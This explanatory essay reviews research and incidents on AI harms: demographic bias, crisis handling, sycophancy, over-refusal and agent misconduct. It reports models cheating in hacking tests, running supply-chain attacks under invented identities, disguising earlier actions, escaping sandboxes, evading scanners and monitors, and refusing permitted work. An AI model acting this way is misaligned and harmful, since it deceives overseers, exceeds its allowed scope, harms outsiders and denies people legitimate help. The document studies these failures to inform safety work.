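Chatbots are more likely to be given a user's name than their race. In a 2004 experiment, two economists sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications, and those with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to ChatGPT. They work at OpenAI, so they could replay the opening messages of real conversations with different names attached.

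The audit found no significant differences in accuracy or other measures of quality by gender or race. An LLM judge found harmful gender stereotypes in under 0.1% of pairs overall, after subtracting cases where the stereotype was reversed. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo but was below 1% for all the newer models.

Small changes in a prompt's wording could remove a difference between responses to users with different names. When a user asked for "5" simple projects for "ECE", the model had to guess between early childhood education and electrical and computer engineering, and the user's name affected its guess. Replacing "5" with "some" removed this effect.

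Eloundou and colleagues also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that name-based bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. Hofmann and colleagues found no clear improvement for dialect, but the two results are compatible. Researchers have used names to test for bias for decades, so developers have had good reason to train against name-based stereotypes, while dialect has had much less attention. The studies also measured different things, since a model could rate a stranger who writes in dialect unfavorably and still answer that person's questions well.

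The reassuring result for names has limits. OpenAI studied its own models, and its judge agreed less with human raters on racial stereotypes than on gender stereotypes. The method also keeps each message the same, so it can't detect unequal treatment that depends on how people write.

### The same identity, signalled in different ways

Whether a model treats groups of users differently depends heavily on how it learns a user's age, gender or race. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) signalled these traits to seven models in six ways and looked for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and trait. The groups got significantly different answers in 20 combinations when the user stated the trait in their message, in nine when the model was given real conversation histories, and in one when the system prompt included a name.

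Some of the clearest differences affected non-binary users. Models could be over 5 percentage points less accurate for them than for men at judging medical claims and everyday moral disputes. Models also more often advised non-binary users to seek medical attention. They recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when those users stated their age.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested medical, salary and legal advice from three models, including the more recent GPT-5.2. Race was signalled through names, dialect, past conversations or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the advice favoured Black users under at least one signal and White users under another. An auditor who relied on one signal would have disagreed with the majority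 of signals about the direction of the racial gap around a third of the time.

Models often don't infer race from indirect signals. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time if the prompt stated their race, but 9.7% of the time from dialect and under 2% from past conversations. Another model, OLMo 2, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers, apparently because OLMo 2 was responding to the wording. Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects and noisy text, and neither adequately explained the stereotypes they found. But Tonneau and colleagues show that a model can give unequal answers without inferring the user's race.

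Past conversations are the most realistic signal of who a user is, but they weaken the paired design because two people's conversations differ in many ways. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) placed 8,011 real conversations before questions about medicine, law, benefits, politics and salaries. In some subjects, the models' responses to Black and White users differed significantly on over half of the questions.

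In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) largely repeated the experiment with other models and measured how big the differences were. Even between the most different groups, salary recommendations differed by at most $571 on average. In the other subjects, the models answered no more than about 2.5 of 50 questions differently.

Both findings can be correct. With thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Kearney and colleagues also measured the probabilities models gave to "yes" and "no", which can shift without changing the answer a user sees.

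A user's earlier conversation affected salary recommendations far more than the user's group did, and could change them by up to $20,000. The best predictor was the conversation's topic, such as travel or a job search. This is still a failure, because the job and the applicant's qualifications were the same, but which users it harms is fairly arbitrary. It would become a group disparity if, for example, women and men regularly discussed different topics before asking about pay.

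### What happens when the model remembers

A chatbot with memory can give the model details such as the user's education and religion in every conversation, though few people open a chat by describing them. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how such details affect models' emotional understanding. They asked 15 models how other people would feel in various situations, such as after an unexpected promotion. The models' memories described either an advantaged user, with money and connections, or a disadvantaged one.

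| Model | No memory | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Six models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, Qwen2.5 was more accurate for disadvantaged users, and the rest showed no significant gap. For Claude, having any profile in memory reduced accuracy by more than the difference between the two profiles, so comparing only the two groups would have missed most of the loss.

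Fang and colleagues also varied gender, age, religion and ethnicity, and which group fared better again depended on the model. DeepSeek-R1 did better for Christian users than for Muslim users, while Qwen3 4B did better for Muslim users. When giving emotional advice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse for women and non-binary people than for men.

These profiles were synthetic, and real memories may contain less about a person's social position. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind studied personalisation with 992 people who asked chatbots for advice daily for five days. Several changes in how people interacted with the chatbots came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. The study was about effects on users, so it doesn't settle whether personalised answers are less accurate for some of them.

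### Telling adaptation from worse service

One objection to all these audits is that a good assistant should adapt to its user. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague than to a frightened patient. Weeber and colleagues note that extreme tiredness with nausea can be a sign of a heart attack in women, so identical medical advice for everyone could be dangerous. Adults who pose as teenagers to test chatbots expect the chatbots to consider the user's apparent age. Adaptation can also help people whose preferences were lost when a reward model averaged them with other people's.

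This is a good objection to treating every difference as bias, but it doesn't excuse most of the failures above. The correct answer to a science question is the same for a professor and a villager. To make their test fairer, Fang and colleagues had nine people review every question and removed any for which at least 20% of the reviewers thought the right answer could depend on the user. A model that becomes less accurate on the remaining questions when given information about the user is providing worse service.

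When the best answer does depend on the user, a swap can separate the two. Show people who have the trait both the answer written for someone like them and the answer written for someone else, without saying which is which. If the model has adapted well, they should prefer their own. Here are some invented ratings out of 10 by people with little schooling who asked about ovulation:

| What the model gave them | Their own answer | The professor's answer |
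|---|---|---|
| An accurate explanation in plain language | 8 | 5 |
| A refusal | 1 | 5 |

The plain explanation adapts to the user, whereas the refusal is worse service. An expert should also check both answers for errors and omissions, because people might prefer a friendly answer that leaves out an important warning.

An adaptation that most people in a group would prefer can still be wrong for some of them. OpenAI's models sometimes recommended an Asian restaurant to users with Asian-sounding names, which some would appreciate and others would find annoying. The case for adapting is stronger when the user has stated a relevant fact than when the model has inferred it from a name.

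Post-training can also teach a model to ignore irrelevant details. Fang and colleagues trained two small models with DPO on 500 examples in which the preferred answer was correct and didn't let the user's profile affect it. For Gemma 2, a 5.5-point advantage for privileged users became a 2.3-point advantage for disadvantaged ones, and overall accuracy rose by about 10 points. For Qwen3, the gap shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models also got slightly worse at following instructions, which is a drawback when a user explicitly asks for advice that takes their circumstances into account.

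## Tests by type of use

A model can be dependable in one kind of work but not in another. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 configurations of language models on conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest overall. In AISI's hacking exercises, the same model tried to cheat in 11.4% of runs.

### Agents on long tasks

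In AISI's cyber tests, an agent has to break into a simulated system to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. Hacking is expected, but each exercise has a defined scope and rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts a model as cheating if it left that scope or took a forbidden shortcut, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that ran the test.

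All five models tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs. If the other models had about as many, chance could easily explain the differences among the three GPT models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of each model's training matter more. The true rates may be higher, because the language model that searched the transcripts could have missed some cases.

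In one exercise, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have worked against weaker security.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning wasn't much better evidence, since Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions. This matters most to people who give an agent work they can't easily check. Unlike a programmer, who can rerun a test, a manager who asks for a 40-page market analysis may have only the agent's account of how it got the numbers.

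In September 2026 AISI published tests of a more serious threat, supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra very hard simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were turned off.

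In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests. Astra typically wrote malicious code and submitted it under invented identities. It sometimes sent harmless contributions first to build trust.

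Clearer instructions reduced attacks by more than 80% in two comparisons. On the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour, AISI told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, and full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. OpenAI reports an earlier AISI count of 60 attacks in 499 runs, which fell to 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. The overall attack rates of 12% and 29.2% may reflect different scenarios or definitions, so neither is a fixed property of the model.

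OpenAI's own tests point the other way on which model is safer:

| Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Completes a supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

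All of these tests left out some of the protections that customers get. Astra may have learned to leave certain targets alone without learning a general rule about staying in scope, which could explain the conflict. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and the planted targets may resemble what Astra saw in that training more than AISI's open-source projects do.

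Astra may instead have attacked because it detected that AISI's scenarios were simulated. Its reasoning often raised this possibility and sometimes identified real mistakes in the simulation. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the 29.2% is much less alarming.

But a model can mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In earlier incidents, models from other companies stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted outside their scope. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents in one of its tests taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in July 2026. A real supply-chain attack would harm the volunteers who maintain the project and everyone who installs it, even if they have never used the model.

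Newer agents do better on most of these tests but worse on one of the most dangerous. Results for ordinary office work look more encouraging. In OpenAI's workplace tests, which deliberately included ambiguous instructions, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases and Astra in 6.8%.

### People in crisis

*K-Bench* used language models to play patients in 200 cases, in conversations of up to 20 turns. Clinicians rated 151 transcripts, and the researchers used those ratings to calibrate GPT-4o, which graded the full set. Scores for clinical judgement averaged 99.8 out of 100. Scores for exploring the risk, which means finding out what is needed to understand the danger, averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. The typical weakness is therefore replying kindly without asking enough about the risk.

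As a judge, GPT-4o matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%. Its perfect agreement on clinical judgement is weak evidence of accuracy if almost every answer passes, because a judge that approved everything would do nearly as well. Its 87.0% agreement on risk exploration is more informative. Only 0.01 points separated the leading configurations overall, so GPT-5.5's first place is weak evidence that it is better than the others, though its high score is still informative.

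Chatbots differ much more in how they respond after a user turns down help than in their first reply. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject. Every conversation included a referral to outside help, and 99.7% had one in the first reply, so a test that graded only that reply would have found little difference between the chatbots. After that, Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94.

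In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer one stopped urging outside help sooner. This is not obviously worse. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of replies after the change of subject. The Claude models rarely repeated it but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Suicide-prevention training for laypeople teaches a third approach, finding out why the person doesn't want help, but only 2.0% of the replies that urged outside help did this.

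More worryingly, chatbots that gave up sooner also more often presented themselves as the user's source of support (rank correlation −0.80). A chatbot probably shouldn't agree when someone says "you're the only one I can actually talk to". One person checked the automated coding on a sample of 100 replies, so the exact rates are uncertain.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how a teenager's replies affect a chatbot's safety. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which covers 18 chatbots and 22 safety criteria. At key points the researchers copied the conversation and had the simulated teenager accept help in one copy and decline it in another. They also ran the whole test with and without a system prompt that gave the user's age and asked the chatbot to put safety first.

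| Failure | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandles emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Helps with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Crosses a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Responds inadequately to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt worked well against behaviour it explicitly discouraged, but did not help when the chatbot had to infer suicide risk. Across all criteria, it reduced the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Without the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 14.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.4%.

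These headline rates overstate how often a teenager would see a failure in one conversation, because they count a scenario as failed if a failure occurs in any of its roughly nine versions. In the conversations that compared accepting with declining help, chatbots without the prompt failed 19.9% of the time when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it. The judge is another source of error, since its agreement with the clinicians was only moderate on replies where a criterion applied (α = 0.66, from 58 cases). The comparison between prompts is more trustworthy than the rates, because the same judge graded both.

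When the teenager pushed back against a limit, failures without the prompt rose by 11.9 percentage points for substance misuse and 11.8 for mental health diagnoses. With the prompt, diagnosis failures still rose by 9.9 points. Conversation length alone can't explain these increases, because the copies of the conversation were identical up to the teenager's reply. Researchers often attribute such failures to length, and Mock and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that chatbots may detect suicidal thoughts less accurately as a conversation goes on.

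Sometimes a chatbot's written reasoning mentioned a risk, but the chatbot then skipped or delayed a step that the criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused it. One chatbot reasoned that the user didn't want to tell anyone, so it wouldn't push resources. This looks like the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described, except that nobody is attacking the model. Post-training teaches a chatbot to respect users' requests, and a person in crisis may ask it to drop the subject.

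OpenAI reports that Astra broke its policies less often than Sol in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. This result is compatible with newer versions stopping referrals sooner, because a reply that omits a referral may not break any policy. Newer models therefore seem to give fewer harmful replies to people in crisis, but it is unclear whether they are better at connecting those people with help.

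### Advice that agrees too readily

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, affects many more people than crisis conversations do. AISI's *Ask Don't Tell* (April 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and on statements made from each question with the same content. For example, a user might ask whether it is fair to skip a friend's wedding over an old argument, or say they are convinced it is.

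Models showed almost no sycophancy when answering questions, but their scores were 24 percentage points higher when responding to statements. Part of that gap arises because a neutral question gives the model no opinion to agree with. The differences among statements are better evidence. Models were more sycophantic when users said they believed something than when they simply stated it. They were most sycophantic when users said they were convinced, so people who are surest of a mistaken view are the least likely to be told they are wrong.

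GPT-4o was clearly worse than the two newer models, so this failure seems to be shrinking. All three did better on medicine and mental health than on hobbies and relationships, though wording still mattered in the higher-stakes subjects. The choice of LLM judge affected scores more than the choice of model, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

AISI found that having a model rewrite the user's statement as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Users can also phrase their own statements as questions. AISI tested only single messages, so sycophancy might return if a user argues over ten turns.

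Developers have a commercial reason not to fix sycophancy completely. In experiments by Cheng (2025), people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This fits Anthropic's finding that conversations with a risk of disempowerment got more thumbs-up ratings than average. The sycophantic answers in Cheng's experiments also made people more certain that they were in the right, so when someone asks about a quarrel, much of the harm may fall on the other person involved.

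### Expert work that looks like misuse

A security engineer checking whether a flaw in her company's software is exploitable may type exactly what a criminal would, and the model can't tell from the request that this is her job. Doctors and biologists have the same problem when they ask about lethal doses or dangerous viruses.

In a safety study by Mock and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the teenagers' conversations but refused to read the chatbots' written reasoning, so the researchers had to use the older Sonnet 5 for that part.

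Even a low rate of needless refusals adds up over a long professional task. If a model wrongly refuses 2% of the steps in legitimate work, and the refusals are independent, a 50-step task has about a 64% chance of at least one refusal. Ordinary tests of over-refusal use single prompts, so they measure only the 2% rate.

OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and adds fewer judgmental caveats. AISI found that Astra very rarely refused to help with AI safety research, which often involves deception, sabotage and other subjects that sound dangerous. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of tasks for clinicians, Astra scored 64.7, adjusted for answer length, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.8 for GPT-5.5. A model that often refused doctors would presumably do badly on that test, but none of these results measures how often Astra refuses biologists,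 doctors or security staff in their daily work.

The averages could also hide a growing problem for a few people. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom its systems flag as potentially high-risk. Security defenders seem especially likely to be flagged by mistake, since much of their work is attacking their own systems. Special access for vetted professionals may help those who can get it.

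A subtler failure is for a model to answer the question but reject the evidence it was given. *The Wrong Kind of Right* (Deng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 2,032 pairs of questions built from a standard test of social stereotypes. Suppose a passage states that the older of two new employees couldn't work the software. A model that has learned to avoid stereotypes about age might say there isn't enough information to tell who struggled, even though it answers correctly when the passage says it was the younger one.

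Models failed on the stereotype-related question but got its counterpart right at rates ranging from 4.7% to 18.9%, while the human participants never made this error. The most recent models still made it, and adding safety-related cues to the prompt could make it substantially more common. Comparisons between base models and their instruction-trained versions suggest that the problem arises in post-training.

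These questions were about stereotypes, so the rates don't carry over to medicine or security. But the failure could plausibly matter to doctors, because the risk of some diseases differs by sex or ancestry. A model that treats every such difference as a prejudice could overlook a relevant fact in a patient's notes. This would be fairly easy to test with pairs of case notes in which the evidence is equally strong but only one conclusion sounds like a stereotype.

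### Customised and open-weight models

Many people use a model that a business other than its developer has adapted, for example as a shop's help desk or a clinic's booking assistant. The business can adapt the model by writing instructions for it or by training it further.

Instructions can make a large difference to safety, as the teen-aware prompt shows. In OpenAI's workplace tests, adding a policy that tells an agent when to get the user's approval cut the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. In *K-Bench*, too, instructions to act therapeutically mostly helped the weaker models. It is an advantage that newer models depend less on such instructions, since a small company building its own agent may not know which ones it needs.

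Further training is riskier because it changes the parameters that produce refusals. Even harmless training data can weaken refusals, and Qi and colleagues' account of shallow refusals offers a possible explanation. For example, a shop might train a model on several thousand good answers to customers, all of which start by helping. If the original model gave helpful openings to 0.1% of harmful requests, and the new training multiplied the odds of such an opening by 20 on every kind of request, that share would rise to about 2%. Nobody would notice a change on the shop's ordinary questions, where the model was already helpful.

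The shop's own tests probably wouldn't reveal the damage either, because they would measure whether the model answers delivery questions correctly. A better check is to give the model the same few hundred harmful requests before and after training. If it handles 300 out of 300 safely afterwards, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar requests is below about 1%.

This check matters more for open-weight models, because a copy that runs on the shop's own computer has no developer's filter. Such models aren't necessarily worse than closed ones before anyone customises them. Nepal and colleagues found no significant difference between open-weight and other chatbots in how long they kept recommending help. But the shop's customers use the customised copy, and they usually can't tell how further training has changed it.

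## Documented incidents and who was harmed

A test usually ends when a judge labels the answer, so it can't show what happens to someone who acts on it. Case reports, which start from the harm and work backwards, can establish that a failure hurt real people and who they were. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended harmlessly or did damage that no one reported.

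### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On April 27 the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version.

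OpenAI admits the model did all of this, but whom it harmed is much less clear. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company's account of the episode includes no estimate of how many made a bad decision because of the update.

The failure began in post-training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes that each looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

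OpenAI then missed the problem before release. Its launch checks included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because real users in a small trial liked it. Users' approval is a poor test for sycophancy because a sycophantic model has learned to win it.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its launch checks and committed to blocking releases over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. But it withdrew only the update, so an earlier version of GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT. The company removed that version when it released GPT-5, brought it back after some paying users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). By then, 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which could be hundreds of thousands of people, according to The Decoder. More than 20,000 people signed petitions related to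 its retirement.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some users loved GPT-4o and that it was causing some users harm they didn't want. The two groups may overlap, since someone can enjoy a conversation that is bad for them.

### Lawsuits over suicides

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that its systems detected how serious his conversations had become but didn't end them. In its reply, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

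Both descriptions of the conversations could be accurate. If so, the system recognised the danger and gave its standard response many times, but did too little when that response didn't work. The number of referrals doesn't show whether ChatGPT behaved safely, because it leaves out everything else the chatbot wrote. In Nepal and colleagues' tests, too, chatbots that all made a referral differed greatly in what they did next.

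OpenAI says the complaint quotes the chats selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. Outsiders may therefore eventually be able to check both accounts.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). One of OpenAI's main responses to the Raine suit was a set of parental controls, which do nothing for adults like the six in these suits. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who can be notified if they may need support. It also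 described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

Some alleged victims weren't the ones talking to the chatbot. Fortune (December 2025) reported the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The man's conversations with ChatGPT allegedly contributed to his mother's death.

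According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a California court began coordinating 12 of the cases against OpenAI in February 2026, and by December 1 there were 33. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

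Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, four months after Florida filed a similar suit (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. The states could win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death if they can show that OpenAI misled its customers.

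Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle suits by families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, as AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reported. A settlement doesn't establish what caused the harm.

One of the California cases suggests that the problem may not be limited to GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to his father's suit, he began telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March, and the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT about six weeks before he began describing these thoughts.

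The number of suicides among users is weak evidence of whether chatbots cause them. Roughly nine in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so at that rate about 81,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. The transcripts are much better evidence because they can show that a chatbot encouraged someone or helped with a plan, but they can't show whether that person would otherwise have lived. The lawsuits can't show whether chatbots prevent more deaths than they cause, because they leave out people whom a chatbot persuaded to seek help.

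### Sexualised images made with Grok

In early 2026 people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, most of whom weren't Grok users. Several women are suing xAI over images of themselves. In September a federal judge in California refused to pause their proposed class action or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling doesn't decide whether xAI is liable.

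Grok's safeguards failed in a different way from GPT-4o's. A model can't reliably tell from a photo-editing request whether the person in the photo has agreed to the edit. The user could be altering their own picture or humiliating a classmate. The only dependable safeguard is to refuse sexualised edits of any real person, even though this means refusing a few people who want them of themselves. Either Grok had no such rule or its safeguards didn't enforce it.

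User ratings would not detect this failure, because the person giving the rating got the picture they asked for. The person in the picture cannot rate it and may learn of it only when someone else sees it.

The EU has since amended its AI Act to ban AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply. Unlike most of OpenAI's changes after the suicides, the ban protects people whether or not they use the product, though only if regulators can enforce it against apps run from outside the EU.

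### Agents that acted outside their tests

In the summer of 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the real internet.

| | How the agents reached outsiders | Most serious outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluation | AISI had deliberately allowed internet access | A maintainer rejected malicious code |
| Anthropic's four incidents | A set-up error left internet access open | Models broke into real systems, and one deleted records |
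| OpenAI's long-task model | The model got around its restrictions | It published results that it should have kept internal |

The AISI and Anthropic incidents happened in hacking exercises with the developers' cyber filters off, so they are much stronger evidence about the models than about the products people can buy.

AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

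Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (3%), where both of Sol's actions occurred. These percentages aren't reliable failure rates, even for this exercise, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but its test imposed work and risk on people who had not agreed to take part. The maintainer had to review the code and resist pressure to accept it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

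In its August report, AISI attributed the behaviour partly to its own set-up. The task was very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents with correct instructions also misbehaved. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid manipulating real people, because it previously wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. By October, AISI was describing what Mythos 5 did as an alignment failure.

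Those two explanations are compatible. In AISI's later simulations with GPT-6 Astra, clearer instructions prevented most attacks, but a well-aligned agent shouldn't need an explicit warning not to deceive a volunteer. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is also adding checks that each task has a permitted solution and monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

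The incidents that Anthropic (2026) describes did more damage. In all four, a prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error by Anthropic or its evaluation partner had given it access. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main site for sharing Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to access a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a company for a fictional one with a similar name, downloaded the real company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

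Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. To check this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it carried on much as before until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

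Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated attacking it as part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Better instructions might have prevented this attack, whereas Mythos 5 would probably have needed different training or a filter to stop it.

Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. However, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. In a simulation of a similar situation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models' rate is much lower, but still high for a model that might be connected to real systems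 by mistake.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for very long periods. Staff asked it to speed up the training of a small language model and post its results only on Slack. The benchmark's instructions called for posting results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and then posted them on GitHub. In another task, it split an access credential into two pieces to get past a security scanner.

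The GitHub post did little harm to outsiders, and other participants in the benchmark used the model's method to set new records. But the restrictions had worked until the model bypassed them, so this failure is harder to blame on a careless set-up. Earlier models had stopped when they met such restrictions.

OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop it. It then replayed some tasks where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which timed out before it ran. Grading such an action by its outcome understates how dangerous it was, because only luck prevented the harm.

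### What incident counts miss

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience found nearly 700 cases of AI agents acting against users' orders between October 2025 and March 2026, and a five-fold rise in reported misbehaviour, according to TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* (2026). The researchers gathered the cases from users' posts on X (Claw Times, 2026).

The rise may not mean that agents behaved worse. If three times as many people used agents, and users became 1.7 times as likely to post about a failure, the number of reports would also rise about fivefold. To calculate a failure rate, the researchers would need to know how many tasks people gave their agents, and mostly only the developers have that information.

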